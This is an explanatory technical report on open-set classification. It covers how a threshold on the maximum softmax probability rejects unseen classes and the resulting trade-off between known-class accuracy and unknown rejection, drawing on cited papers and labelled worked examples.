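# Rejecting unseen classes with a probability threshold: known-class accuracy against unknown-class detection

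## What a classifier does with a class it has never seen

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes: photographs by the animal they show, news stories by subject, scanned marks by letter. Developers usually build one by training a neural network on labelled examples, using a list of labels fixed before training starts. The result is a closed-set classifier, which can answer only with one of the K classes on that list, though the world contains far more. The best-known image recognition contest uses 1,000 classes from the ImageNet collection, while WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, holds more than 100,000, according to *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther, 2022).

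A classifier in use will eventually receive an input from a class that is not on its list, and it will still return one of the listed labels. The simplest remedy is to answer "unknown" when the label's probability falls below a threshold. A higher threshold rejects more inputs from missing classes, but also more inputs that the classifier would have labelled correctly. In open-set recognition, the general form of this problem, a system must label inputs from the listed classes and reject all others.

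### From an image to a label

Suppose a classifier with three classes, dog, cat and horse, receives a photograph of a fox. (The fox example comes from *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025), where the classifier has only dog and cat classes. The numbers below are made up.) The network first turns the pixels into features, a list of numbers that training has made useful for telling the three animals apart. Its last layer has one set of weights per class. For each class, it multiplies the features by the weights and adds up the products to get a single raw number, called the logit. A fox looks more like a dog than like a horse, so the logits might be 2 for dog, 1 for cat and −1 for horse.

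Logits can take any value, negative ones included, and they have no fixed total. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. Writing $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$, it gives that class

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

For the fox, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 10.48. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.705 for dog, 0.259 for cat and 0.035 for horse. The classifier returns "dog" because it has the highest probability.

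The classifier can only choose among the classes it knows, so it cannot answer "none of these", whatever the photograph shows. Softmax gives every known class a positive probability, and these probabilities sum to one, which leaves none for anything else. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) states that softmax "by construction" cannot return that answer. Even when all the logits are equal, each of the K known classes gets a probability of 1/K. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 10 from every logit in the example gives −8, −9 and −11 but does not change the probabilities. A class can therefore win with a low logit as long as the other logits are lower.

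Classifiers that don't use softmax can also give an unseen class a known label. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, separates two groups of training examples with a flat boundary and gives everything on one side the same label, however far it lies from any example. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a "dog" classifier trained with only frogs and birds as counterexamples. A raccoon falls on the dog side of the boundary because training didn't give the dog region an outer edge.

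### The rejection rule

The largest of the K probabilities is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. The rejection rule compares it with a threshold θ:

$$\text{answer}(x) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_k \, p_k(x) & \text{if } \max_k p_k(x) \ge \theta \\ \text{"unknown"} & \text{if } \max_k p_k(x) < \theta \end{cases}$$

With θ at 0.8, the system labels the fox "unknown" because its highest probability is 0.705. A clear photograph of a dog might produce logits of 5, 1 and −1, which give dog a probability of 0.98, so the system would answer "dog". The rule relies on the classifier spreading probability over several known classes when an input belongs to none of them, so that no class gets a high probability. This happens often enough to make the rule useful, but some inputs from unseen classes get very high probabilities.

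The rule needs no retraining because it uses numbers that the network already produces. An engineer can therefore add it to a model that somebody else trained, and can change θ later without changing anything else. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of check a "dependent" rejector because it works from the predictor's own output. The paper compares it with a separate filter that screens inputs before they reach the predictor, and with a single model that learns to predict and reject together. The separate filter can save computation because the predictor doesn't process rejected inputs, but it can't use signs that the predictor is performing poorly on an input. The joint model can do better than either, but it requires a new training procedure. According to the paper, the dependent rejector is limited by the quality of its confidence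 measure, which here is the MSP.

A threshold θ at or below 1/K accepts every input. The K class probabilities sum to one, so their average is 1/K, and the largest cannot be below the average. This limit is one half for two classes, one third for the dog, cat and horse classifier, and 0.001 for the thousand classes of the ImageNet contest. A threshold of 0.4 therefore has no effect on a two-class problem but may reject many inputs on a thousand-class one, which is one reason not to copy a threshold from one system to another.

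At θ = 1, it also matters whether the rule accepts scores equal to the threshold. Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, accept an input when its score is at least θ, as in the rule above, whereas Palechor and colleagues accept it only when the score is strictly greater than θ. Networks give some inputs from missing classes a probability so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1. At θ = 1, the first rule still accepts those inputs, while the strict rule rejects every input.

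### Known, unknown, negative and surrogate

A known class is one of the K classes the classifier was trained to recognize. An unknown class was absent from training, but its members may appear when the classifier is used. Whether a class is unknown depends on the classifier, so "fox" is an unknown class for the classifier above but a known class for one trained to recognize foxes.

Many methods also train on negative examples, which show things outside the list, so that the network learns to reject them. Much of the literature calls the classes of these examples "known unknowns", a name that Palechor and colleagues drop as "more confusing than helpful". In their easiest test, the known classes are ImageNet's 116 dog classes, the negatives come from 67 classes of other four-legged animals, and the unknowns come from 166 non-animal classes. The network trains on dogs and, in some versions,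 on the other four-legged animals too. The 8,300 non-animal images appear only in the final test.

Readers of a published result need to check which of these groups it concerns. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) uses the same negative classes in training, validation and testing. The test images are new but come from classes the network has trained on, so a good rejection rate shows that it has learned to reject those classes and is weak evidence that it would reject others. Palechor and colleagues found that the two methods trained on negatives rejected new images from those classes better than plain softmax did, but lost most of that advantage on unknown classes in the two harder tests.

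Surrogate unknowns are examples from outside the known classes that an engineer uses only to choose θ, never to train the network. They stand in for the real unknowns, which are unavailable by definition. Cruz and colleagues chose a threshold using about 9,800 images from one set of classes outside their networks' thousand known classes. They then applied it unchanged to seven other collections, including wildlife photographs, indoor and outdoor scenes, and close-ups of textures.

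Other authors divide classes differently. Dhamija and colleagues start from an infinite set of all classes and call everything outside the known ones unknown, including the negatives, the small part available for training. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) adds classes that have no training examples but do have a description, such as a list of attributes, from which a system might still recognise their members. This report counts such classes as unknown because a threshold on the MSP does not use descriptions.

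### What a low probability can mean

Suppose the three-class system receives a blurred photograph of a small dog, which is one of its known classes, and the logits are again 2, 1 and −1. The MSP is 0.705, as it was for the fox, so the rule again returns "unknown". Hendrickx and colleagues call a refusal ambiguity rejection when the input lies in a region where the classifier cannot reliably tell the known classes apart. This can happen because the classes overlap there, since the measurements leave out whatever would separate them, or because the model is too simple for the true boundary. More training data does not fix either problem.

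The fox calls for a different kind of rejection, and the category that Hendrickx and colleagues offer for it, novelty rejection, fits only roughly. They define a novel input as one that is too dissimilar to anything in training. A picture of a known dog from a broken camera can be novel in that sense, while an unknown class need not be. In the middle test of Palechor and colleagues, the known classes are hunting dogs and the unknown ones are other four-legged animals, which share fur and many other features with them. An input is unknown in the open-set sense because of its class, and its distance from the training data is at best a clue to that.

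The right next step depends on why the score was low. A person who receives the blurred dog has to choose among existing labels, while a person who receives the fox needs a new label and may want to start collecting examples of foxes. The MSP is a single number and cannot distinguish the two cases, so "unknown" in the rule means only that no known class scored high enough.

Another task, out-of-distribution detection, often goes by the same name, and this confusion does more harm. Taken literally, it means deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data, and a distribution can change while the classes stay the same. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, shown to a classifier whose training dogs sat on grass. The correct label is still "dog". They call this covariate shift, in which P(X), the distribution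 of inputs, changes but P(Y|X), the distribution of labels given the input, does not. The arrival of new classes is called semantic shift, and its formal definition is less settled. Tamang and colleagues define it as a change in P(Y|X), while *COOkeD* (2025) defines it as a change in P(Y), the distribution of labels.

Cruz and colleagues faced this problem in their own system, which had to recognise objects in snow and fog. Those conditions were out of distribution with respect to the training images, but an open-set system should still accept known objects seen in them. An often suggested two-stage approach uses a detector to reject everything out of distribution and a classifier to name what remains. In this system, an accurate detector would have rejected known objects because of the weather, before the classifier could name them.

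Most recent work on classification distinguishes new classes from changes in the style or quality of the input. *COOkeD* counts inputs with changed lighting, style or quality as in-distribution because the classifier should handle them. *SmoothOperator* (2026) describes open-set recognition as the case in which new classes appear while the input domain stays largely unchanged. For text, *Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (2025) separates new classes from changes such as level of formality, which should not trigger a rejection, and adds that this separation is hard to achieve without examples of the outliers during training.

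Some older experiments do not separate unseen classes from known classes in data from a new source. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews by members of the public, then gave it product reviews and snippets from professional film critics as out-of-distribution inputs. The MSP was higher for a random review from the original collection than for a random outside one in about 95% of pairs with the product reviews and 94% with the critics' snippets. The MSP therefore detected the change of source well. But a product review can also be positive or negative, so an open-set system that rejected it would be rejecting a known class. Rejection might still be prudent if the classifier does badly on product reviews, but it would then be guarding against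 a likely error on a known class rather than detecting an unseen one. The same paper also includes tests with missing classes, such as a classifier trained on newsgroup posts about 15 subjects and then given posts about five others.

### Where the rule comes from

The idea of rejecting doubtful inputs is much older than the interest in unknown classes. C. K. Chow proposed a reject option for character recognition in 1957, which Dalitz's *kNN Confidence and Rejection* credits as the first step in this direction. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between error rate and rejection rate. The rule is to reject an input when its highest class probability falls below a threshold. Hellman and Raviv's *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (1970) stated the rule for two classes, with a threshold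 of at least one half, which is the 1/K floor for K = 2.

This is formally the same rule as the one above, but Chow's proof that it is the best possible requires the true probabilities and a complete list of classes. Geng and colleagues stress the second condition. They note that classification with a reject option still works under the closed-set assumption, and that its purpose is to avoid mistaking one known class for another. Once the inputs can include foxes, the proof no longer applies, and only experiment can show how well the threshold works.

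Thresholds against outsiders did exist in practice. Scheirer and colleagues point to tests of face recognition, where a system had to decide whether the person in front of the camera was enrolled at all, and where a match counted only if its score reached an operating threshold. What they found missing was a definition of the problem outside such test protocols, and their 2013 paper supplied one. It starts from open space, the region far from any training example, where there is no good basis for any known label. A recognition function f takes the value 1 wherever it gives the label of interest and 0 elsewhere. Its open space risk is the share of that labelled region which lies in open space:

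$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

where O is the open space and $S_o$ is a large ball that contains both it and the training examples. Open-set recognition then means finding the f that minimises the sum of this risk and the ordinary error on the training data, with a constant to weight one against the other. The "dog" classifier that swallowed the raccoon does well on training error and very badly on open space risk, since half of all space is "dog" to it.

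The same paper offers a measure of how open a problem is:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

Openness is zero when the test contains only the classes used in training and all of them are targets. It is about 24% for 116 dog classes tested together with 166 unknown classes. Geng and colleagues later noticed that the formula can turn negative when a system trains on more classes than it has to recognise, so they replaced the number of target classes with the number of training classes. Openness depends on the number of classes and not on how similar they are, so it is a poor measure of difficulty. For the dog classifier, 166 unknown kinds of furniture would give the same openness as 166 unknown kinds of wolf.

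Hendrycks and Gimpel brought the threshold into deep learning in its present form. They took the MSP from ordinary trained networks and measured how well it separated correct predictions from incorrect ones, and familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, in image classification, text and speech. They treated these as related problems and used the same score for both. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the MSP as a general-purpose baseline that was still not trivial to beat five years later. In 2024, Cruz and colleagues were still comparing their own method with it, on networks with a thousand known classes.

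## Why unseen classes often get lower probabilities, and why many do not

When inputs can come from outside the list, the probability that an input x belongs to class k is the product of two factors:

$$P(k \mid x) = P(\text{known} \mid x)\cdot P(k \mid x, \text{known})$$

The probability that an input x belongs to known class k is the product of two factors. The first is the probability that x comes from any of the K known classes, and the second is the probability that it belongs to class k if it does. A closed-set classifier is trained only on examples from the known classes, so its softmax probabilities estimate the second factor and carry no direct information about the first.

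Suppose that, of all the inputs that look like a certain photograph, 90% come from unknown classes, 9.5% are dogs, 0.4% are cats and 0.1% are horses. A classifier that had learned its three classes perfectly would give dog a probability of 0.095/0.1, or 0.95. With θ at 0.9, the system would answer "dog" and be wrong about nine times in ten. The 0.95 is correct if the photograph must show one of the three animals, so more accurate probabilities over the known classes would not help.

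A threshold on the MSP therefore rejects unknown classes only where the two factors fall together, that is, where inputs from outside the list also leave the classifier undecided between the classes on it. Probability theory does not require this. Bayes' rule shows what the missing factor depends on:

$$P(\text{known} \mid x) = \frac{\alpha\, p_{\text{kn}}(x)}{\alpha\, p_{\text{kn}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{un}}(x)}$$

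where α is the share of inputs that come from known classes, and $p_{\text{kn}}$ and $p_{\text{un}}$ are the densities of known and unknown inputs, which measure how common inputs like x are within each group. Training data from the known classes can reveal $p_{\text{kn}}$, but not α or $p_{\text{un}}$.

### What Chow's rule guarantees

The threshold in Chow's rule balances the cost of a wrong answer against the cost of giving none. Let a wrong label cost 1, a rejection cost c and a correct label cost nothing. Answering with the most probable class has an expected cost of 1 − max P(k|x), so rejecting has a lower expected cost when that class's probability is below 1 − c. The multi-class form in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) also rejects at exactly 1 − c, where the two choices cost the same. For two classes and c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based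 on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 then lead to the same decision, because both are above the threshold.

Chow's proof requires exact knowledge of the true probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes as impossible in practice. Networks' probability estimates can be badly wrong even on known classes. Unknown classes add a separate problem that perfect estimates would not remove. Chow's rule is still optimal if P(k|x) is the full product of the two factors and accepting an unknown input costs the same as any other error. But a closed-set classifier supplies only the second factor, which is never smaller than the product, so the same threshold accepts every input that the correct rule would accept, and others. For the photograph above, answering "dog" has an expected cost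 of 0.905, compared with 0.2 for rejecting it.

Raising θ compensates fully only if the first factor, P(known|x), is the same for every input. Otherwise the correct threshold on the second factor is (1 − c)/P(known|x), which varies with the input.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule when a system should reject both unknown inputs and known ones that it would probably mislabel. It rejects x when

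$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\Big(1-\max_k P(k\mid x,\text{known})\Big) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p_{\text{un}}(x)}{p_{\text{kn}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

where $c_{\text{in}}$ is the cost of rejecting a known input and $c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of accepting an unknown one. The first term measures doubt between the known classes, and the second measures how much more typical x is of unknown inputs than of known ones. When accepting unknowns costs nothing, the second term vanishes and the rule reduces to Chow's. In general, though, a large second term can justify rejecting an input whose MSP is close to 1.

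The same paper proves that a fixed threshold on the known-class probabilities can make arbitrarily bad decisions. In its example, the known classes are equally probable for every input. The dog, cat and horse classifier would then give each class a probability of one third, both for an input certain to be one of the three animals and for an input almost certain to be a fox, so a threshold must accept both or reject both. This worst case rules out a general guarantee for the MSP, but it does not show how often real classes behave this way, which depends on what networks do with unfamiliar inputs.

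### What softmax keeps and what it discards

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula by the exponential of the largest logit gives

$$\max_k p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq \text{top}} e^{-(z_{\text{top}} - z_j)}}$$

so the MSP depends only on how far the top logit leads each of the others. Logits of 10, 5 and 5 give two leads of 5 and a top probability of 1/(1 + 2e⁻⁵), or 0.987. Logits of 2, −3 and −3 have the same leads and also give 0.987. Losing the overall level matters if a high logit means that the network found many signs of a class. Matan and colleagues had noticed this by 1990, as Dhamija and colleagues recount, and added a constant to the denominator so that uniformly low logits would produce low probabilities.

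Multiplying the logits by a constant changes the top probability, unlike adding the same constant to all of them. Logits of 2, 1 and 1 give a top probability of 0.576. Multiplying all three by five raises the top probability to 0.987 without changing the order of the classes.

Networks can produce this kind of scaling because of how the last layer works. Treat the features as an arrow φ, and the weights for class k as another arrow $W_k$. If the layer adds no constant to each logit (a bias term), then

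$$z_k = \lVert \varphi \rVert \, \lVert W_k \rVert \cos \alpha_k$$

where the double bars denote length and $\alpha_k$ is the angle between the two arrows. This form appears in van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*. Doubling the length of the features doubles every logit, and so doubles every lead. The MSP therefore rises with the length of the features, often called their magnitude, as well as with how clearly they point towards one class. At the other extreme, features of length zero make every logit zero and every probability 1/K, the lowest MSP possible. A layer with bias terms would instead return whatever probabilities the biases produce.

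The lead that a class needs also grows with the number of classes. If all the other logits are equal, reaching a probability p takes a lead of

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln(K-1)$$

For a probability of 0.9, this is about 4.4 with 10 classes and 9.1 with 1,000. Van den Bergh and colleagues derive the same expression for a lead over the second-highest logit that is always sufficient, since the hardest case is when all the other classes tie for second. If only one other class has a logit close to the highest and the rest have negligible probability, a lead of 2.2 is enough even with 1,000 classes. An unknown input that resembles a single known class can therefore get a high probability without an especially large logit.

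### Why many unknown inputs score lower

Training rewards a network for giving the correct class a probability close to 1, which requires a large lead over the other logits. The cosines in the logit formula cannot exceed 1, and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, keeps the weights small. As van den Bergh and colleagues explain, training therefore pushes the network to produce long features for its training examples. It does not do this for unseen classes, and an input with few of the patterns the network learned to detect may produce short features and a low MSP.

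Dhamija and colleagues observed this in a small network trained on handwritten digits, which they restricted to two features per image so that they could plot them. Characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, often produced shorter features than digits did. But the two groups overlapped, and the network gave most of the Devanagari characters a high probability for some digit. A threshold strict enough to reject nearly all of them would also have rejected most of the digits. Two features leave little room to keep ten classes apart, so the overlap may not be as severe in ordinary networks, which use hundreds or thousands of features. Van den Bergh and colleagues give a similar warning about plots of this kind.

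Unknown inputs can also score lower because the evidence is split between several known classes. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) examined the pre-softmax class scores of a network trained on ImageNet and found that the scores of related classes tended to rise together. A photograph of a great white shark also raised the scores of other sharks, whales and large fish, but not those of birds or baseballs. A fish species outside the known classes may raise several of these scores by similar amounts, and softmax then divides the probability among them.

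How widely the probability is shared depends on the list of classes as well as on the input. The fox in the earlier example had logits of 2 for dog, 1 for cat and −1 for horse, and an MSP of 0.705. Adding a wolf class that also gets a logit of 2 lowers the MSP to 0.41. Removing the cat class instead raises it to 0.95. The fox is an unseen class in all three cases, but its score looks confident only when the cat class is removed. This example holds the other logits fixed, although retraining with a different list would change them too.

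A threshold can also catch some unknown inputs that resemble a known class. Bendale and Boult describe images from unlisted classes that produce nearly the same pattern of scores as a known class, only weaker. This can happen when the unlisted class is closely related to a known one or when the object is small in the picture. A method that looks for unusual patterns may miss such an image. But when the scores are weaker, the top score leads the others by less, so the MSP can still fall below θ. Bendale and Boult kept a threshold in their own method for this reason. They were still sceptical of thresholding alone, arguing that it rejects uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes and that only a small fraction of unknown inputs behave as thresholding requires.

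### Do unknown classes produce smaller features?

For some years, unknown images seemed to produce shorter feature vectors than known ones, but Cruz and colleagues found the opposite in large networks trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. In one illustration, they took 20 images from a single known class and, from each of five outside collections, 20 images that the network had mistaken for that class. The feature vectors of the known images had an average length of 3.48, while the averages for the five outside groups ranged from 5.26 to 5.92. Images selected for this mistake do not represent unknown inputs in general, but Cruz and colleagues report the same tendency across several networks and several types of unknown image.

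They had expected a network to learn only the features it needs for its own classes. Instead, unknown images produced strong responses in features that respond only weakly to members of the predicted class. Many such responses, each multiplied by some weight, can add up to a high logit. The logit divided by feature length averaged 2.64 for the known images and between 1.49 and 1.84 for the unknown ones, so the unknown images' feature vectors were less aligned with the predicted class. They were also longer, which made up for the difference. Multiplying each average by the average feature length gives a highest logit of roughly 9 for the known images and between 8 and 10 for the unknown ones.

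Van den Bergh and colleagues later found smaller features for unknown classes again, also using ImageNet photographs. They trained a medium-sized network from scratch on subsets of the classes, including in the test with 116 dog classes described earlier, so that it could not have seen the unknown classes in earlier training. Image size and the difficulty of the photographs therefore cannot explain the disagreement by themselves.

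Cruz and colleagues suggest that the direction of the effect may depend on the training objective and the training data, and note that earlier work on small collections with ten classes had found smaller features. The two ImageNet studies also differ in network size and number of known classes. At least one of Cruz and colleagues' networks had first learned to fill in missing parts of images, a task that favors representing details no class label depends on. With so many differences, the comparison does not identify the cause. An engineer who wants to rely on feature length has to measure it on the network they plan to use.

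The MSP depends on more than the length of the features. On two of the large ImageNet networks that Cruz and colleagues tested, a random known image had a higher MSP than a random unknown one in 79% to 92% of pairs, depending on the network and the collection of unknown images. If unknown images do have longer features in such networks, those features must often point less clearly toward any one class, by enough to outweigh the extra length.

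### Confidence far from the training data

A threshold cannot be counted on to reject inputs that resemble nothing in training, and open space risk helps to explain why. Open space risk is the share of a class's labelled region that lies far from the training data. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) defines "far" by drawing a ball of fixed radius around each training example. Open space is the part of a much larger ball that lies outside all the small ones.

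With two classes and a threshold θ of 0.9, the classifier labels an input only when the top logit leads by at least 2.2. The difference between the two logits is linear in the features, so the rejected inputs form a strip of fixed width along the boundary between the classes. A higher θ widens the strip, but the labelled regions on either side still extend forever, so the open space risk hardly changes.

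Some scores decline with distance from the training examples. Bendale and Boult prove that a sum of such scores, with no negative weights, always has a threshold at which the open space risk is zero, because the accepted region can be shrunk until it lies close to the data. They note that the system may recognise little beyond its training examples at this threshold, and that the result does not cover every classifier with a rejection rule. Rejecting inputs close to the boundary of a linear support vector machine does not control open space risk, and neither does thresholding the output of a convolutional network, then the usual kind of network for images.

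Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result for a large family of networks. A ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within region l, the logits follow a single linear formula, $f(x) = V^l x + a^l$, where the matrix $V^l$ has one row per class. If no region's matrix has two identical rows, then for almost every input x, the highest class probability the network gives to the scaled input αx tends to 1 as α grows.

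The proof multiplies x by a growing factor α, which moves it outwards from the origin along a straight line. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, so the line cannot re-enter a region it has left and must eventually stay in one. There, the logit of class k is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the class's row. The constants $a_k$ stay the same as α grows, so the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ gains a lead over every other class that grows in proportion to α, and its softmax probability approaches 1. The word "almost" excludes the directions in which two classes tie for the largest value, which together have zero volume.

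The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU units, including those with average or max pooling. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way of making a network less confident, only delays the effect. The paper describes the assumption about identical rows as very weak, since it is hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks it in every outer region. The theorem does not cover transformers, the design behind many current image and language models, because their attention layers do not divide the input space into linear regions.

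The theorem's need for unlimited inputs is a more serious restriction. Pixel values have a fixed range, usually scaled to between 0 and 1, so a photograph multiplied by a large enough number is no longer a valid image. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not apply directly to images. To test how much this matters, they multiplied random noise images by increasing amounts until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. When they then forced the pixels back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still received a confidence above 95%. A network can therefore be highly confident about meaningless images with valid pixel values, although these images were constructed to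 produce high confidence.

High confidence far from the data is a property of these networks, not of softmax itself. Hein and colleagues prove that confidence is low there for radial basis function networks, an older design in which each logit is a sum of functions that peak at the training examples and fall towards zero with distance. Far from all the training examples, the logits are therefore nearly equal, and each class gets a probability close to 1/K.

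### Confidence on real unknown classes

Unknown classes in practice are rarely scaled-up noise, so ordinary images of other things are more useful evidence. Hein and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 network's average MSP was 0.95 on new images from its own classes and between 0.74 and 0.80 on four collections of other images. It was 0.83 on smoothed noise, higher than on any of the four collections, so a lack of resemblance to the known classes did not ensure a low score. The digit network's average MSP did fall as images looked less like digits, from 0.82 on handwritten letters to 0.65 on pictures of clothing and 0.49 on small grey photographs.

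Averages can hide the unknowns with the highest scores, which are the ones that cause trouble for a threshold. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted these in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*. Biologists use classifiers to count plankton in water samples, which always contain organisms and debris that the classifier has not been trained to name. For each of three datasets, the researchers trained a single linear layer on top of an unchanged DINOv2, a general-purpose image model. Each classifier labelled more than 96% of known images correctly.

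| Dataset | Known classes | Average MSP, known | Average MSP, unknown | Known images at 0.90 or above | Unknown images at 0.90 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltic Sea animal plankton | 10 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 89.2% | 28.0% |
| Baltic Sea plant-like plankton | 41 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 91.4% | 50.4% |
| Swiss lake plankton | 19 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 91.6% | 38.5% |

Unknown images get lower probabilities on average than known ones in all three datasets, as expected. Yet even a threshold of 0.90 would accept half of the unknown images in the second dataset. DINOv2 is a transformer, so the theorem about ReLU networks does not account for these scores. The classifiers are also accurate on the known classes, so poor classification does not explain the scores either.

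The unknown images included both debris and unlisted organisms. Debris was harder to reject in the first dataset, where 57.1% of the bubbles and fibres scored at least 0.90, compared with 24.4% of the unlisted organisms. The second dataset showed a smaller difference in the same direction, based on only 125 images of beads. In the lake images, the two groups were about equal.

The errors for each unknown class also fell mostly into one or a few known classes. In the first dataset, the classifier labelled most bivalves as gastropods, the group that includes snails, and often labelled fibres as calanoid copepods, a type of small crustacean. Such results are unsurprising given the two-factor identity. If a bivalve had to be one of the ten listed classes, gastropod could well be the best answer, so a classifier can be right to give it a high conditional probability even when the image almost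 certainly belongs to none of them. Because the errors are concentrated in a few classes, they do not cancel out when biologists add up the counts, and a sample with many bivalves will appear to contain more gastropods than it does.

Even so, the MSP separated known from unknown images better than several other scores that Chen and colleagues tested on all three datasets, including scores based on distance from the known classes. When a random known image was paired with a random unknown one, the known image had the higher MSP in 92%, 88% and 89% of pairs on the three datasets.

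## What raising the threshold gains and loses

The classifier mislabels some of the known plankton images that score at least 0.90, so the share of known images that meet this threshold overstates how many useful answers would remain. Measuring the trade-off requires counting correct labels, wrong labels and rejections separately.

### Rates for known and unknown inputs

The system can give a known input the right label, give it a wrong one, or reject it. For an unknown input every label is wrong, so the only question is whether the system rejects it. Dhamija and colleagues therefore measure the two groups separately, with a pair of rates adapted from tests of face recognition. The correct classification rate (CCR) is the share of all known inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all unknown inputs that it accepts as some known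 class. Writing s(x) for the MSP of input x,

$$\text{CCR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{known inputs with } s(x) \ge \theta \text{ and the right label}}{\text{all known inputs}}$$

$$\text{FPR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{unknown inputs with } s(x) \ge \theta}{\text{all unknown inputs}}$$

The unknown rejection rate (URR) is 1 − FPR. The known rejection rate is the share of known inputs whose MSP falls below θ. It is usually smaller than 1 − CCR, which also counts known inputs that the system accepts but mislabels.

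FPR has two meanings in papers on this problem. In the FPR above, a positive is an input that the system accepts as known, so the FPR is the share of unknown inputs that the system accepts. Papers that treat "unknown" as the positive class use FPR for the share of known inputs that the system rejects. *OpenAUC* (2022), a paper on how to score open-set systems, uses both meanings. Its "open-set FPR" is the FPR defined here, while its FPR for the unknown class is the rejection rate for known inputs.

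CCR is an average over known inputs, so classes with more test images count for more. Palechor and colleagues point out that even with balanced classes, the average would not show if a system always got one class right and another wrong. Van den Bergh and colleagues computed CCR for each class in a test with handwritten digits as the known classes and letters as the unknown ones. With plain training and one threshold for all ten digits, CCR ranged from 86.7% to 97.9% across the digits and the five scores they compared, including the MSP.

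### Why both rates fall together

Raising a trained classifier's threshold from θ to θ′ cannot increase CCR or FPR. Every input with an MSP of at least θ′ also has one of at least θ, so any input accepted at θ′ was already accepted at θ. The threshold doesn't affect the predicted labels or the total each rate is divided by.

CCR and FPR both stay the same if no score lies between the two thresholds. The proof covers a single trained classifier, because retraining changes the scores and can raise CCR while lowering FPR.

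Rejecting unknown inputs can lose correct answers because their scores overlap with those of correctly labelled known inputs. The proof doesn't show that this loss is inevitable. If every correctly labelled known input scored higher than every unknown one, a threshold between the two groups would reject all the unknowns and keep every correct answer. Palechor and colleagues plotted these scores for networks with plain training on their three ImageNet tests. Even in the easiest test, with dogs as the known classes and non-animals as the unknown ones, most unknown images got a high probability for some breed of dog. In the harder tests, many unknown images got a very high probability for a known class.

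Accuracy among the accepted known inputs can rise or fall as θ increases, because fewer inputs are accepted as well as fewer labelled correctly. It usually rises, because wrong labels tend to have lower probabilities than correct ones. But suppose the system accepts 100 known inputs and mislabels two of them, each with a probability of 0.999. If a higher threshold then rejects 50 of the correctly labelled inputs and neither of the mistakes, accuracy among accepted inputs drops from 98% to 96%.

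### A worked example

The counts below are invented. They describe a classifier tested on 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown inputs.

| θ | Known, right label | Known, wrong label | Known, rejected | Unknown, accepted | CCR | FPR | Accuracy among accepted knowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 50 | 0 | 1,000 | 95% | 100% | 95.0% |
| 0.5 | 940 | 40 | 20 | 700 | 94% | 70% | 95.9% |
| 0.7 | 910 | 25 | 65 | 450 | 91% | 45% | 97.3% |
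| 0.9 | 840 | 10 | 150 | 250 | 84% | 25% | 98.8% |
| 0.99 | 600 | 2 | 398 | 80 | 60% | 8% | 99.7% |

As θ rises from 0 to 0.99, CCR falls from 95% to 60%, while accuracy among the accepted known inputs rises from 95% to 99.7%. At θ = 0.99, "known accuracy" could mean either figure, or it could mean closed-set accuracy, the share of known inputs that the classifier labels correctly when it cannot reject any. Closed-set accuracy stays at 95% whatever the threshold. The term is therefore ambiguous without a definition, and a reader who sees a known accuracy of 99.7% also needs to know how many known inputs the system rejected.

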